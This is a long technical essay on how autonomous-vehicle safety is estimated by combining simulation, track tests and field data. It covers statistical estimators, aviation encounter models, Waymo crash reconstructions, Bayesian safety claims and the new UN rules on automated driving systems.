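A fleet's software may change before it has driven far enough to give a good estimate of its failure rate. Testers can then use results from the previous version in place of simulated ones. Suppose version 1 has completed 10,000 scenarios and testers run version 2 on a random 100 of them. They can estimate version 2's failure rate as version 1's rate plus the average change from version 1 to version 2 on those 100 scenarios. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.9, this estimate is about as precise as one from 500 trials of version 2 alone.

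Pairing two versions of a system is harder than pairing a drive with its simulation, because nobody can repeat the same traffic on an open road. Testers have to stage the old scenario on a track, rebuild it in a simulator or accept a looser match. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues allow a match by category, such as pairing a real night drive in a city with the average result for such drives, as long as the two are correlated. The old scenarios must also represent how the new version will be used, so logs from city streets cannot stand in for freeway driving.

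Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) removed the need for pairs in *X4Val*. They trained a neural network on 1,000 tests from each of five earlier versions of a driving program, then adapted it to the current version using only 200 tests. The network then predicted results for another 257 scenarios that the current version had not driven. This reduced the variance by 38.4% compared with using the 200 tests alone. With so few additional scenarios, even a perfect predictor could have reduced it by only 56%. Here too, real driving was replaced by a simulation in which the car's actions affected what happened next.

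X4Val uses old results only to train the network. The estimate itself has to come from tests of the current version and from scenarios that represent the conditions in which that version will operate. The network also must not be trained on the test results used to correct it. Otherwise it could memorise them, and the differences between its predictions and those results would shrink towards zero even if its other predictions were poor. X4Val avoids this by dividing the 200 tests into groups and predicting each group's results with a network trained on the other groups.

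The same method can use test results from one place to improve an estimate for another. When the researchers used results from the United States to help estimate a driving program's average error in Germany, the variance of the estimate fell by 15–20%.

Results from earlier versions are least informative about faults that an update introduces, because those versions didn't have them. If version 2 has a new fault that affects 1 in 1,000 scenarios, 100 new trials have about a 10% chance of revealing it, however many scenarios version 1 completed.

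### Which cases to test for real

Random pairs are an inefficient way to find faults, so engineers prefer to use scarce track time on cases where the simulator predicts trouble, as Fremont and colleagues did with two of their seven cases. But putting only such cases into the correction formula can give an absurd result.

Suppose the simulated car fails in 2% of scenarios. The real car fails in 60% of those and in 0.5% of the scenarios that the simulated car passes, so its overall failure rate is 1.7%. If engineers run 100 real trials, all in scenarios where the simulated car fails, about 60 fail. The average real result minus the average simulated result in these trials is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Adding this to the simulated rate of 2% gives an impossible failure rate of −38%.

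They can avoid this by testing both groups and weighting each by its share of operation. The estimate is then 0.02 times the real failure rate among predicted failures plus 0.98 times the real failure rate among predicted passes. Within each group, they still have to pick cases at random. The next table compares ways of using 100 real trials alongside 10,000 simulated runs:

| Real trials | Expected real failures | Standard error of the estimate (percentage points) |
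|---|---|---|
| 100 random, without simulation | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 random, paired and corrected at full strength | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 12 predicted failures, 88 predicted passes | 8 | 0.8 |
| 50 of each | 30 | 1.0 |
| 100 predicted failures | 60 | No valid estimate |

Splitting real trials equally between predicted passes and predicted failures finds about 18 times as many failures as random testing and still gives a better estimate. The estimate is most precise when most trials test predicted passes, because these make up 98% of operation and account for nearly all the remaining uncertainty. Engineers who want more examples of failures to fix can test more predicted failures, at some loss of precision.

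An early US military procedure called model-test-model combined simulation with field testing. Analysts simulated a planned field exercise, ran the exercise and collected data, then adjusted the model's inputs until its output matched the field results. They also had to provide evidence that the model reproduced the exercise well enough for further use. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) lists test design and system evaluation among the uses of simulation.

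Model-test-model differs from the paired estimators because analysts adjust the model to match a field exercise, and then can't use the same exercise to measure the model's bias. They would need new, randomly chosen trials, or they would have to keep some of the original data out of the adjustment, as X4Val does.

Newer designs use earlier results to choose each real test. In the method by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, every case has a known chance of selection, which is higher for cases whose results are likely to differ most from the prediction. Testers then weight the results as in importance sampling, and a small share of purely random selection gives every case a nonzero chance. In experiments on image classification and numerical prediction, the method gave more accurate estimates than earlier ones, but the researchers did not test it on vehicles or robots. *Active Real-World Factor-Based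 Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies this kind of selection to real robots, with a limit of 100 trials that vary the camera viewpoint, table height and object position.

Other designs only look for failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses corrected simulation results to predict where the target system will fail, and favours cases unlike those already tested. The method found up to twice as many failures as random selection and earlier search methods. But it doesn't give each case a known chance of selection, so testers can't reweight its results to estimate a failure rate.

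Developers who choose the pairs could also cheat by running the real trials on cases they expect to go well. In MetaFine, the platform draws the paired cases at random and the laboratory has to run them. A regulator could require the same of a car manufacturer.

### Why rare catastrophes are different

Suppose a simulated car crashes in 100 of ten million scenarios, a rate of 1 in 100,000, and testers run 100 random scenarios in both simulation and reality without a crash in either. Every difference within a pair is zero, so the correction and its estimated error are both zero. The formula gives a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of only 10% of that value. But by the zero-failure bound, 100 pairs without a disagreement show only that simulation and reality disagree in fewer than 3% of scenarios, so the real crash rate could be thousands of times higher than the estimate.

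To show that crashes missed by the simulator happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 scenarios, testers would need 300,000 random pairs without such a crash. They would need as many real scenarios to establish the same limit for all crashes without a simulator.

Estimating a very small probability takes many real trials even when real and simulated outcomes are highly correlated. At 95% confidence, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes 384 million trials with plain sampling. With a correlation of 0.9, testers would still need about 73 million real trials.

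The correlation may also be lower in the scenarios that matter most, those where the system fails. In one driving experiment by Parashar and colleagues, the less realistic simulation's results had an average correlation of only about 0.15 with the predicted results of the more realistic one in the regions where failures occurred. By Sim2Val's formula, that would reduce the variance by about 2%. A high correlation across all scenarios can hide a poor match in emergencies if it comes from ordinary driving, where both cars keep a safe distance. Both *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* estimate averages and leave measures of extreme outcomes to future work.

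Intervals like SureSim's are valid for any number of pairs and avoid the false certainty of a zero standard error. But they are far too wide to support a claim about a one-in-a-million event. Testing more of the crashes the simulator predicts doesn't narrow them enough, because the crashes it misses happen in scenarios that the simulated car passes.

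## How can field exposure and simulated outcomes give one estimate of risk?

Paired trials reveal little about rare crashes, because hardly any pair contains one. Field data can still help if testers split the problem in two. A fleet that has never crashed in a close cut-in has still recorded many close cut-ins, so its logs show how often they occur. A simulator can then show how often the car fails in them. Zhao and colleagues write the weighted sum over scenario classes described earlier as

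$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Here *wᵢ* is the share of real operation that falls in class *i*, and *θᵢ* is the probability of failure within that class. The next table shows an invented example with three classes. The shares come from 100,000 field scenarios and the failure probabilities from simulation.

| Class | Share of operation | Failure probability | Failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
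| Ordinary driving | 0.95 | 1 in 10 million | 0.095 |
| Busy junctions | 0.049 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.49 |
| Close cut-ins | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1 | | About 1.6 |

Close cut-ins make up a thousandth of the driving and almost two thirds of the risk.

### How errors carry through

The field sample contains only 100 close cut-ins, so their share has a standard error of about 10%. An error of that size would change the total by 0.1 failures per million, or 6%. An error in the simulator can change the total more. If the real car fails in close cut-ins three times as often as the simulated one, the total rises from 1.6 to 3.6 per million. The same threefold error in ordinary driving would raise it only to 1.8. Scarce paired trials are therefore most useful in the classes that contribute most to the total.

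Errors in the estimates of exposure and failure rate multiply. If close cut-ins are twice as common as estimated from the logs and the car fails in them three times as often as in simulation, their contribution to risk is six times the estimate.

Ordinary driving still needs a lot of simulation because it makes up such a large share of driving that even a tiny failure probability can add noticeably to the total risk. About 100,000 runs would measure the failure probability in close cut-ins to within 10%. But testers would need 28.5 million simulated runs of ordinary driving without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it adds less than 0.1 failures per million.

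The shares also depend on the car. A robotaxi that leaves long gaps may experience more cut-ins than a human driver would, so shares from human traffic may not apply to it. The shares change over time as well, and Zhao and colleagues list new roads and roadworks among the unsolved problems in estimating an operational profile.

### Aircraft encounters from radar tracks

Aviation has combined recorded traffic with simulation in this way since the 1980s, when engineers were testing TCAS, the collision-avoidance system airliners carry today. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers search radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other, extract variables such as height and speed, and fit an encounter model, which gives the probability of each kind of encounter. For the generation of models that preceded ACAS X, they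 used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States.

An encounter model usually consists of two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probabilities. The first gives the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the second gives the changes from one moment to the next. The links preserve patterns in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. If air traffic controllers are in contact with both aircraft, the model has to generate their paths together, because a controller's instructions affect both. Otherwise it can generate them separately.

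Engineers simulate the sampled encounters with and without the collision-avoidance system and calculate

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}.$$

According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduced risk in earlier simulations by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) when both carried it and their pilots responded.

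Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, sampled 500,000 encounters to test version 7.1 of TCAS in simulation. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares that version with a newer system in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The world's jets now fly 75 million hours a year, so they would take 400 years to fly that much. Simulation can cover so many hours because it skips those in which no other aircraft comes near.

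If the encounter model makes every kind of encounter twice as common as it really is, the probabilities of a near collision with and without the system both double, so the risk ratio stays the same. An error in the mix of encounters doesn't cancel out in this way. For example, a system might prevent 99% of near collisions between aircraft flying straight, but only 80% of those in which one aircraft manoeuvres late. If late manoeuvres cause 10% of the near collisions that would happen without the system, the risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. If the true share is 20%, the ratio is 0.048.

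The ratio also depends on whether pilots obey TCAS, and the 62-fold reduction assumes that both crews do. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the crew of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

### What flight tests add

Flight tests are too few to measure a risk ratio, but they can show where the simulation is wrong. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. They used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools, and found several performance problems. Katz and colleagues stress that such tests aren't meant to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements. The aircraft have to stay safely apart at all times, so the encounters leave out the most dangerous geometries.

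The team then tested ACAS Xa in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months. These flights showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed changes. Monitoring continues after deployment, because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report every time they instruct a pilot to manoeuvre. Analysts can compare these reports with the simulated encounters.

Nobody can check the final collision rate quickly, because jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years at current traffic levels. Aviation therefore relies on checking the parts of the estimate, but those parts go out of date. TCAS was developed when traffic was lighter, and it began to issue too many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew.

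An encounter model also suits only certain uses. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019), a study of drone traffic, warns that encounters designed to trigger last-minute avoidance may not suit a system meant to keep aircraft well apart. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement. Both problems are harder for car developers, because a few variables can describe two aircraft converging in open sky, but an encounter at a junction also depends on the road layout, the signals, parked cars and everyone else nearby.

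### Putting the software into past fatal crashes

Crash records are another source of dangerous situations, and Waymo used them for the Chandler simulations that it cites in place of a result on deaths. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017, of which 92 had usable records. The study then excluded roles that Waymo's car could not take, such as those of motorcycles and heavy lorries, and crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or without a suitable map. This left 72 crashes.

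An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo would use the reconstructions. In each crash, Scanlon and colleagues distinguished the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react to it. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave them 91 roles to simulate.

If the original driver was speeding and the Waymo software that replaces them keeps to the limit, its car reaches the junction later and avoids the crash only because of the timing. The researchers therefore shifted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They started Waymo's car far enough away that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle. The other driver never tried to avoid the crash, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

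| Role of Waymo's software | Cases | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In 20 of the 32 crashes that the software avoided as responder, it needed no hard braking or sharp steering.

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because many of the original initiators ran red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic, which software that follows the rules will seldom do. Every case in the study is also a crash that people failed to avoid, so the set can't include crashes that only an automated car would cause. The study therefore supplies only some of the terms in the risk sum. Scanlon and colleagues say that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety.

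The sample is also small. If these 39 responder cases are typical, avoiding 32 of them is compatible with a true success rate between about 67% and 91%. The reconstructions add uncertainty because police files rarely describe the surrounding traffic, so the simulations mostly had no other cars to block the view or the escape route. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level. The five repeats gave nearly identical results, but they all used the same reconstructed speeds and positions, so they show only that the software and simulator are consistent.

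The field data can't compare robotaxis with attentive, sober drivers, but a later study partly fills this gap. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software and a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the danger in simulations of 16 responder conflicts from the Chandler crashes. The software prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The standard is demanding because no human driver is always this attentive. But a difference of two collisions in 16 cases could easily be chance, and the comparison covers only the reaction once a conflict has begun.

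### Simulating what the test driver prevented

Waymo has also combined real exposure with simulated outcomes for its own test drives. When a test driver takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulating this by running the software version that was in the car from the position and speed recorded just before the takeover. If the simulated car's path overlaps with that of another road user, the researchers also simulate how that person might have reacted. A driver behind, for example, would probably have braked.

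Testers can add these simulated collisions to the real ones and divide by the miles driven. The miles are real, so the exposure needs no model, and only the few seconds after each takeover are simulated. But those seconds matter a great deal because they include the cases in which the test driver saw danger. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes modelling other people's behaviour as an active area of research. It also states Waymo's view that neither simulation nor driving alone can support a confident decision to deploy.

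The takeovers also help check test coverage. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The researchers reviewed simulated collisions after takeovers to confirm that these scenarios covered the challenges that came up on the road.

### A term for scenarios nobody has seen

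The risk sum needs one more term, for types of scenario that are absent from both the logs and the simulator. Testers can estimate how common these are with a method called Good–Turing estimation. If *f₁* types have appeared exactly once in *n* observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that an observation whose type appears nowhere else in the log would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log. Exactly *f₁* of the *n* observations are like this. A type with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the expected unseen share and *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of *f₁*/*n*, and these are almost equal when *p* is small.

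In the invented example, suppose five of the 100,000 field scenarios fit none of the three classes and are all different, such as a loose horse or a collapsed crane. Testers could then build these five in the simulator. But five types that each appeared only once also imply that unseen types make up about 5 in 100,000 scenarios, or 50 per million.

If the car failed in all of the unseen situations, they would add 50 failures per million, about thirty times the 1.6 from the known classes, but if it failed in 1% of them, they would add only 0.5. The estimate gives the size of the unseen share, not the car's failure rate within it. The size is also rough, because a count of five is compatible with an unseen share of roughly 20 to 120 per million.

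The field record sets an upper limit on this term. If the car completed all 100,000 scenarios without failing, the zero-failure bound puts its total failure probability below 30 per million. That total includes failures in both known and unseen types, so it is probably too pessimistic here to assume that every unseen type ends in failure. The risk could still be almost twenty times the simulated estimate.

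### How the definition of a type changes the answer

Good–Turing estimates depend on how finely testers divide scenarios into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with data from wearable motion sensors, recorded during everyday activities. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. Each refinement increased the share of recordings whose type had little data. With a still finer division, about 95% of recordings belonged to types with fewer than five recordings.

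That 95% describes rarely seen types and does not estimate the unseen share. Pal and colleagues calculated their results from each type's observed frequency, which is zero for a type that never appeared.

If testers refined the driving example in the same way, by also recording the weather, time of day and road surface, the number of types seen once might rise from five to 500, and the estimated unseen share from 0.005% to 0.5%. Most of the new types would be minor variations, such as a familiar cut-in during drizzle at dusk. Assuming that the car fails in all of them would give a risk far above the limit from the clean field record. Very broad types lower the estimated unseen share instead. If "object on the road" is a single type, a fallen power line doesn't count as new once the car has encountered a mattress.

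*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that "case" can refer to a whole driving situation or to a small change in a camera image, and that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. A useful definition of a case would group scenarios that the car handles in the same way, but testers often can't know which those are until they have tested them.

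Duplicate records can also make the unseen share look too small. If ten robotaxis pass the same burst water main, the log contains ten examples of a type that occurred once, so testers should count them as one event. If no type appears exactly once, the formula gives an unseen share of zero, which is falsely certain. The same false certainty arises when paired trials happen to contain no disagreements.

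### Simulation as prior belief, field results as new data

In the example, simulation and exposure data suggest about 1.6 failures per million scenarios, while the failure-free field record shows only that there are fewer than 30 per million. Bayesian inference can combine the two. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a belief about the failure probability, and updates it with the field results. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible value of *θ*, and few assessors could justify one in such detail.

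In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior belief that the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the car fails at most twice per million scenarios". The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with this statement would give after the field results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of this method to road testing.

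Suppose the assessor has confidence *a* that *θ* is no higher than a target *ε*, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit *b*. After *n* scenarios without failure, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

The worst prior puts all the favourable belief at *ε*, the highest failure probability that still meets the target. It puts all the doubt just above *b*, where an unsafe car would be most likely to produce a clean record by luck.

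With *a* = 90%, a target of 2 failures per million and a limit of 10, the 100,000 clean scenarios raise the assessor's confidence in the limit to 95.2%. The zero-failure bound would require 300,000 clean scenarios for about the same confidence. The field scenarios can be used this way only if the assessor sets the prior before seeing whether the car passed them. The assessor may first count how often each scenario type occurred, but adjusting the simulator to match the outcomes would break this rule.

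Prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing required. Kalra and Paddock's minimum was 275 million miles without a road death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate would need 76 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that high prior confidence could make the required amount of testing feasible, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states that some targets will remain too high to verify.

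### What happens after a failure

A single failure can wipe out the advantage of a favourable prior. The worst case is now that a good car would be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. Without a lower limit on *θ*, confidence drops to zero and later driving cannot restore it, so the assessor also has to justify such a limit. If the limit is 1 in 10 million, the example requires about 540,000 scenarios with no more than one failure, compared with 474,000 for a bound that uses no prior.

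Details missing from the field data can make the result look better than it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compared two assessors with the same prior beliefs, one who knows only that one failure occurred and one who also knows which kind it was.

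The first assessor can regain the lost confidence after enough further successes, but the second can't. The stated beliefs allow for a good monitor that almost never makes that mistake, so seeing it once is strong evidence of a bad monitor. The less detailed record supports the more optimistic claim, even though both assessors reason conservatively. To regain confidence, the second assessor needs evidence for a lower limit on each kind of failure separately. Salako and Muhammad did not model errors in deciding whether an intervention was necessary. That decision often requires simulating what would have happened without the intervention.

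### How much of the claim comes from the prior

The main objection to this approach is that the prior can do most of the work. Here is the number of clean scenarios needed for 95% confidence in the example, depending on the assessor's starting confidence in the target:

| Prior confidence | Clean scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 368,000 |
| 70% | 262,000 |
| 90% | 93,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no driving evidence, while one who starts with 50% needs more driving than the zero-failure bound requires. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem about ultra-reliable software. Conservative inference still depends on the assessor's initial belief, but it requires the assessor to state that belief in one sentence, which a sceptic can challenge.

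In this case, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the car meets the target. The known classes account for 1.6 of the 2 failures per million that the target allows. To stay within it, the car must fail in fewer than about 1 in 120 of the unseen scenarios, and no simulation can test whether it does. Even if the unseen scenarios added no failures, the car would meet the target only if the simulator underestimated failures in close cut-ins by no more than about 40%. Checking this directly would take roughly 16,000 real close cut-ins, which a car would meet in about 16 million ordinary scenarios.

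Salako and Muhammad suggest structured interviews with experts as one way to set the prior confidence, drawing on test results, the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems. They accept that this evidence may not lead to a single correct number, and recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values. If one expert says 70% and another says 90%, the assessor should report that 100,000 clean scenarios raise confidence in the limit from 70% to only 84%, or from 90% to 95%.

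## What must a safety case show about combined coverage?

A figure such as 1.6 failures per million scenarios is only as reliable as the field logs, simulator and judgements behind it. Developers set out their reasoning for such a figure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence such as test results, and reasons why the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim or the argument for it.

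A claim means little until the reader knows where it applies. The University of York's *SACE*, a guide to safety cases for autonomous systems, therefore begins with the operating context and has developers define what the system can do on its own.

### One claim and its evidence

In the invented example from the previous section, 100 of 100,000 field scenarios were close cut-ins, and the simulated car failed in 1 of every 1,000 such cut-ins. Suppose the developer counts only collisions as failures and claims that, within its ODD, the car collides in close cut-ins fewer than 2 times per million scenarios of all kinds. That claim depends on several smaller ones:

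| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Close cut-ins make up at most 0.118% of operation | 100 among 100,000 field scenarios | The logs come from one city with patient drivers |
| The simulated car collides in at most 0.118% of close cut-ins | 100 collisions in 100,000 simulated cut-ins | The simulated drivers never cut in and brake at the same time |
| The real car collides in at most 1% of the close cut-ins that the simulated car passes | 300 such cases, picked at random and repeated on a track without a collision | The simulator and the track tests both leave out glare |
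| The released software is the software that the developer tested | Version records | An update changed how the car brakes |

The percentages are upper limits at 95% confidence. If *w* is the share of close cut-ins, *s* the simulated collision rate and *m* the rate of real collisions that the simulator misses, the collision rate in close cut-ins is at most

$$w\,(s+m)=0.00118\times(0.00118+0.01)\approx 0.000013,$$

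or 13 per million scenarios. The evidence therefore does not support the claim of 2 per million. This calculation is cautious in treating every simulated collision as a real one, but that adds little. Nearly all of the 13 comes from *m*, which only the track trials limit, so another million simulated cut-ins would hardly change the result.

The developer would need about 5,800 track trials without a collision to support the original claim. At the pace of the track tests described earlier, 25 runs per half-day, that would take more than 230 half-days. The developer could instead claim 14 per million, or argue from other evidence that the simulator misses fewer collisions.

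Confidence in even the weaker claim is below 95%. Each of the three limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. If a safety case gives 95% confidence for each piece of evidence and the same for the conclusion, its argument contains an error, though all its test results may be correct.

### What a defeater does to the argument

Suppose a reviewer notices that all the track trials took place around midday and that the simulation doesn't model camera glare. Neither kind of test then shows how the car handles a cut-in against a low sun. The test results are still true, but they no longer support a claim about all close cut-ins.

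If 5% of close cut-ins happened against a low sun and the car failed in every one, these cut-ins would cause 59 collisions per million scenarios. The field logs should contain about five such cut-ins, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. But five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, which would still mean 27 collisions per million scenarios.

The developer can close this gap with 300 successful track trials at low sun. These would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate and 0.6 collisions per million on the contribution of such cut-ins. The collision bound is much tighter than the one for all close cut-ins, with the same number of trials, because these cut-ins are much rarer. Alternatively, the developer could add glare to the simulator and check it against real images, or exclude driving into a low sun from the ODD.

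A collision on the road is a different kind of defeater, because it can show that the claim itself is false. The developer has to respond by changing the car, the ODD or the claim, rather than by improving the argument.

Reviewers can only raise the defeaters they think of. Simon Burton, writing for the University of York, considers simulation and similar methods good for showing that a system copes with known causes of failure, but less suited to arguing that it will cope with unknown ones. He concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, and that developers must validate a simulation before using it to justify fewer real-vehicle tests.

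The design of the software also limits how far developers can divide a claim. In an end-to-end system, one AI model does the whole driving task, so there may be no intermediate result to check. Developers may then be unable to show separately that the car detects the other vehicle and that it brakes in time. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has raised this issue at the UN, with concerns that include poor visibility into decisions and difficulty finding the cause of an accident.

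### Where the UN rules stand

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, approved two closely matching sets of rules on automated driving systems. Both make the safety case central, but their legal effects differ.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to an agreement of 1998 whose parties include the United States. Twelve parties, among them China, the EU, Japan and the United States, established it by consensus vote on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It does not become national law automatically. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each party is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into its own rules, or to give written notice of why it can't. (NHTSA is the US road-safety agency.)

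UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the agreement six months, until 30 January 2027, to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one fifth of them object, and it will enter into force on the date of its adoption. It will not then bind parties that have objected or given notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected entry into force about a month after the June vote, which doesn't fit the later notice.

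### What the rules require on coverage

Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main provisions of Regulation 185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selects scenarios and explores their parameters, including cases in which the system must start a fallback response |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | The manufacturer's test plans explain the method, metrics and targets it uses to determine reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries |
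| 8.3.1.4(g) | The evidence reasonably covers foreseeable conditions and events in the intended area, including conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor verifies that the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests is sufficient for the claims in the safety case |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | The assessor verifies that the set of tests is suitable, particularly in its coverage, consistency and relevance |

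UN working papers use the same numbers for the paragraphs on selecting scenarios and on combined coverage. Foretellix also cites paragraph 5.3.2.13, on how manufacturers identify and generate scenarios. That appears to be its number in GTR 26, and in Regulation 185 it would be 7.3.2.13.

An annex lets manufacturers measure coverage by both the scenarios they test and the behaviour the car shows. They must cover normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and failures of the system itself, such as a broken sensor. In the cut-in example, a safety case would therefore also need tests in which the radar fails just as the other car moves across.

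Miles driven are evidence, contrary to what Foretellix tells developers, although a mileage total by itself is weak evidence of coverage. Real-world results are one of the three kinds of evidence that paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 combines, and without field logs nobody would know how common close cut-ins are. An assessor can reject a safety case for poor coverage, but the quoted provisions set no coverage figure below which the assessor must do so, even though Foretellix calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

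### When a simulator counts as credible

The new rules also require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet credibility criteria. Here, a simulator is credible if it has been shown to be fit for the claim it supports. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, authorities would evaluate whether test environments are suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance (EUR-Lex) already has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual tools.

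ISO/PAS 34506:2026 covers how to qualify a virtual test environment, including its performance, development process and use. For the cut-in simulator, performance would include how closely its braking distances and verdicts match those of the real car. Development would include whether engineers tested the brake model and tracked changes to it. Use would include whether testers stay within the range of cases for which they checked the simulator.

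Each of these can fail while the others hold. A simulator that matches reality well for gaps above 10 m may be wrong at 6 m, where the brakes work at their limit, so its accuracy at larger gaps would not justify using it there. A sound development process can't replace a comparison with real trials, because a team can follow a careful process and still build the wrong model. And if the failure rates match for the wrong reasons, as in the glare example from the discussion of the reality gap, a review of the sensor model might reveal the error.

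The credibility a virtual test needs before it can replace a physical one is still under discussion. Participants at a UN workshop on this question considered a British and European Commission proposal based on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the qualifications of authorities among the outstanding issues. The safety margin matters for the cut-in claim because simulator errors change the verdict only in close cases.

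### Who decides that a gap is closed

Suppose a developer lists four conditions for cut-ins. The simulator covers rain, track tests cover night, field logs cover low sun, and all three cover dry daylight. Combined coverage is then 100%, although the evidence for low sun may be only five cut-ins where luck prevented a collision, and nobody has tested rain at night. The quoted provisions don't determine whether an assessor should accept this coverage.

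In draft guidance from April 2026, the European Commission proposed that assessors consider the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the type of scenario and compliance with road rules, together with how these depend on each other. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal adds that none of these alone can document coverage robustly. This would count against a safety case that listed rain and night separately but never combined them, though it would not settle how many tests of the combination are enough.

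The manufacturer first decides what the safety case must show about combined coverage by choosing the metric and the target. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type-approval authority then reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor does so under GTR 26. A reviewer who thinks simulated rain can't stand in for real rain can reject the argument, while another reviewer may accept it.

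This matters more under the 1958 agreement, because other countries recognise the resulting approval. Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive approvals from elsewhere, and the British representative replied that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals. One country's decision that a gap is closed can therefore allow cars onto the roads of another country whose own experts never examined the question.

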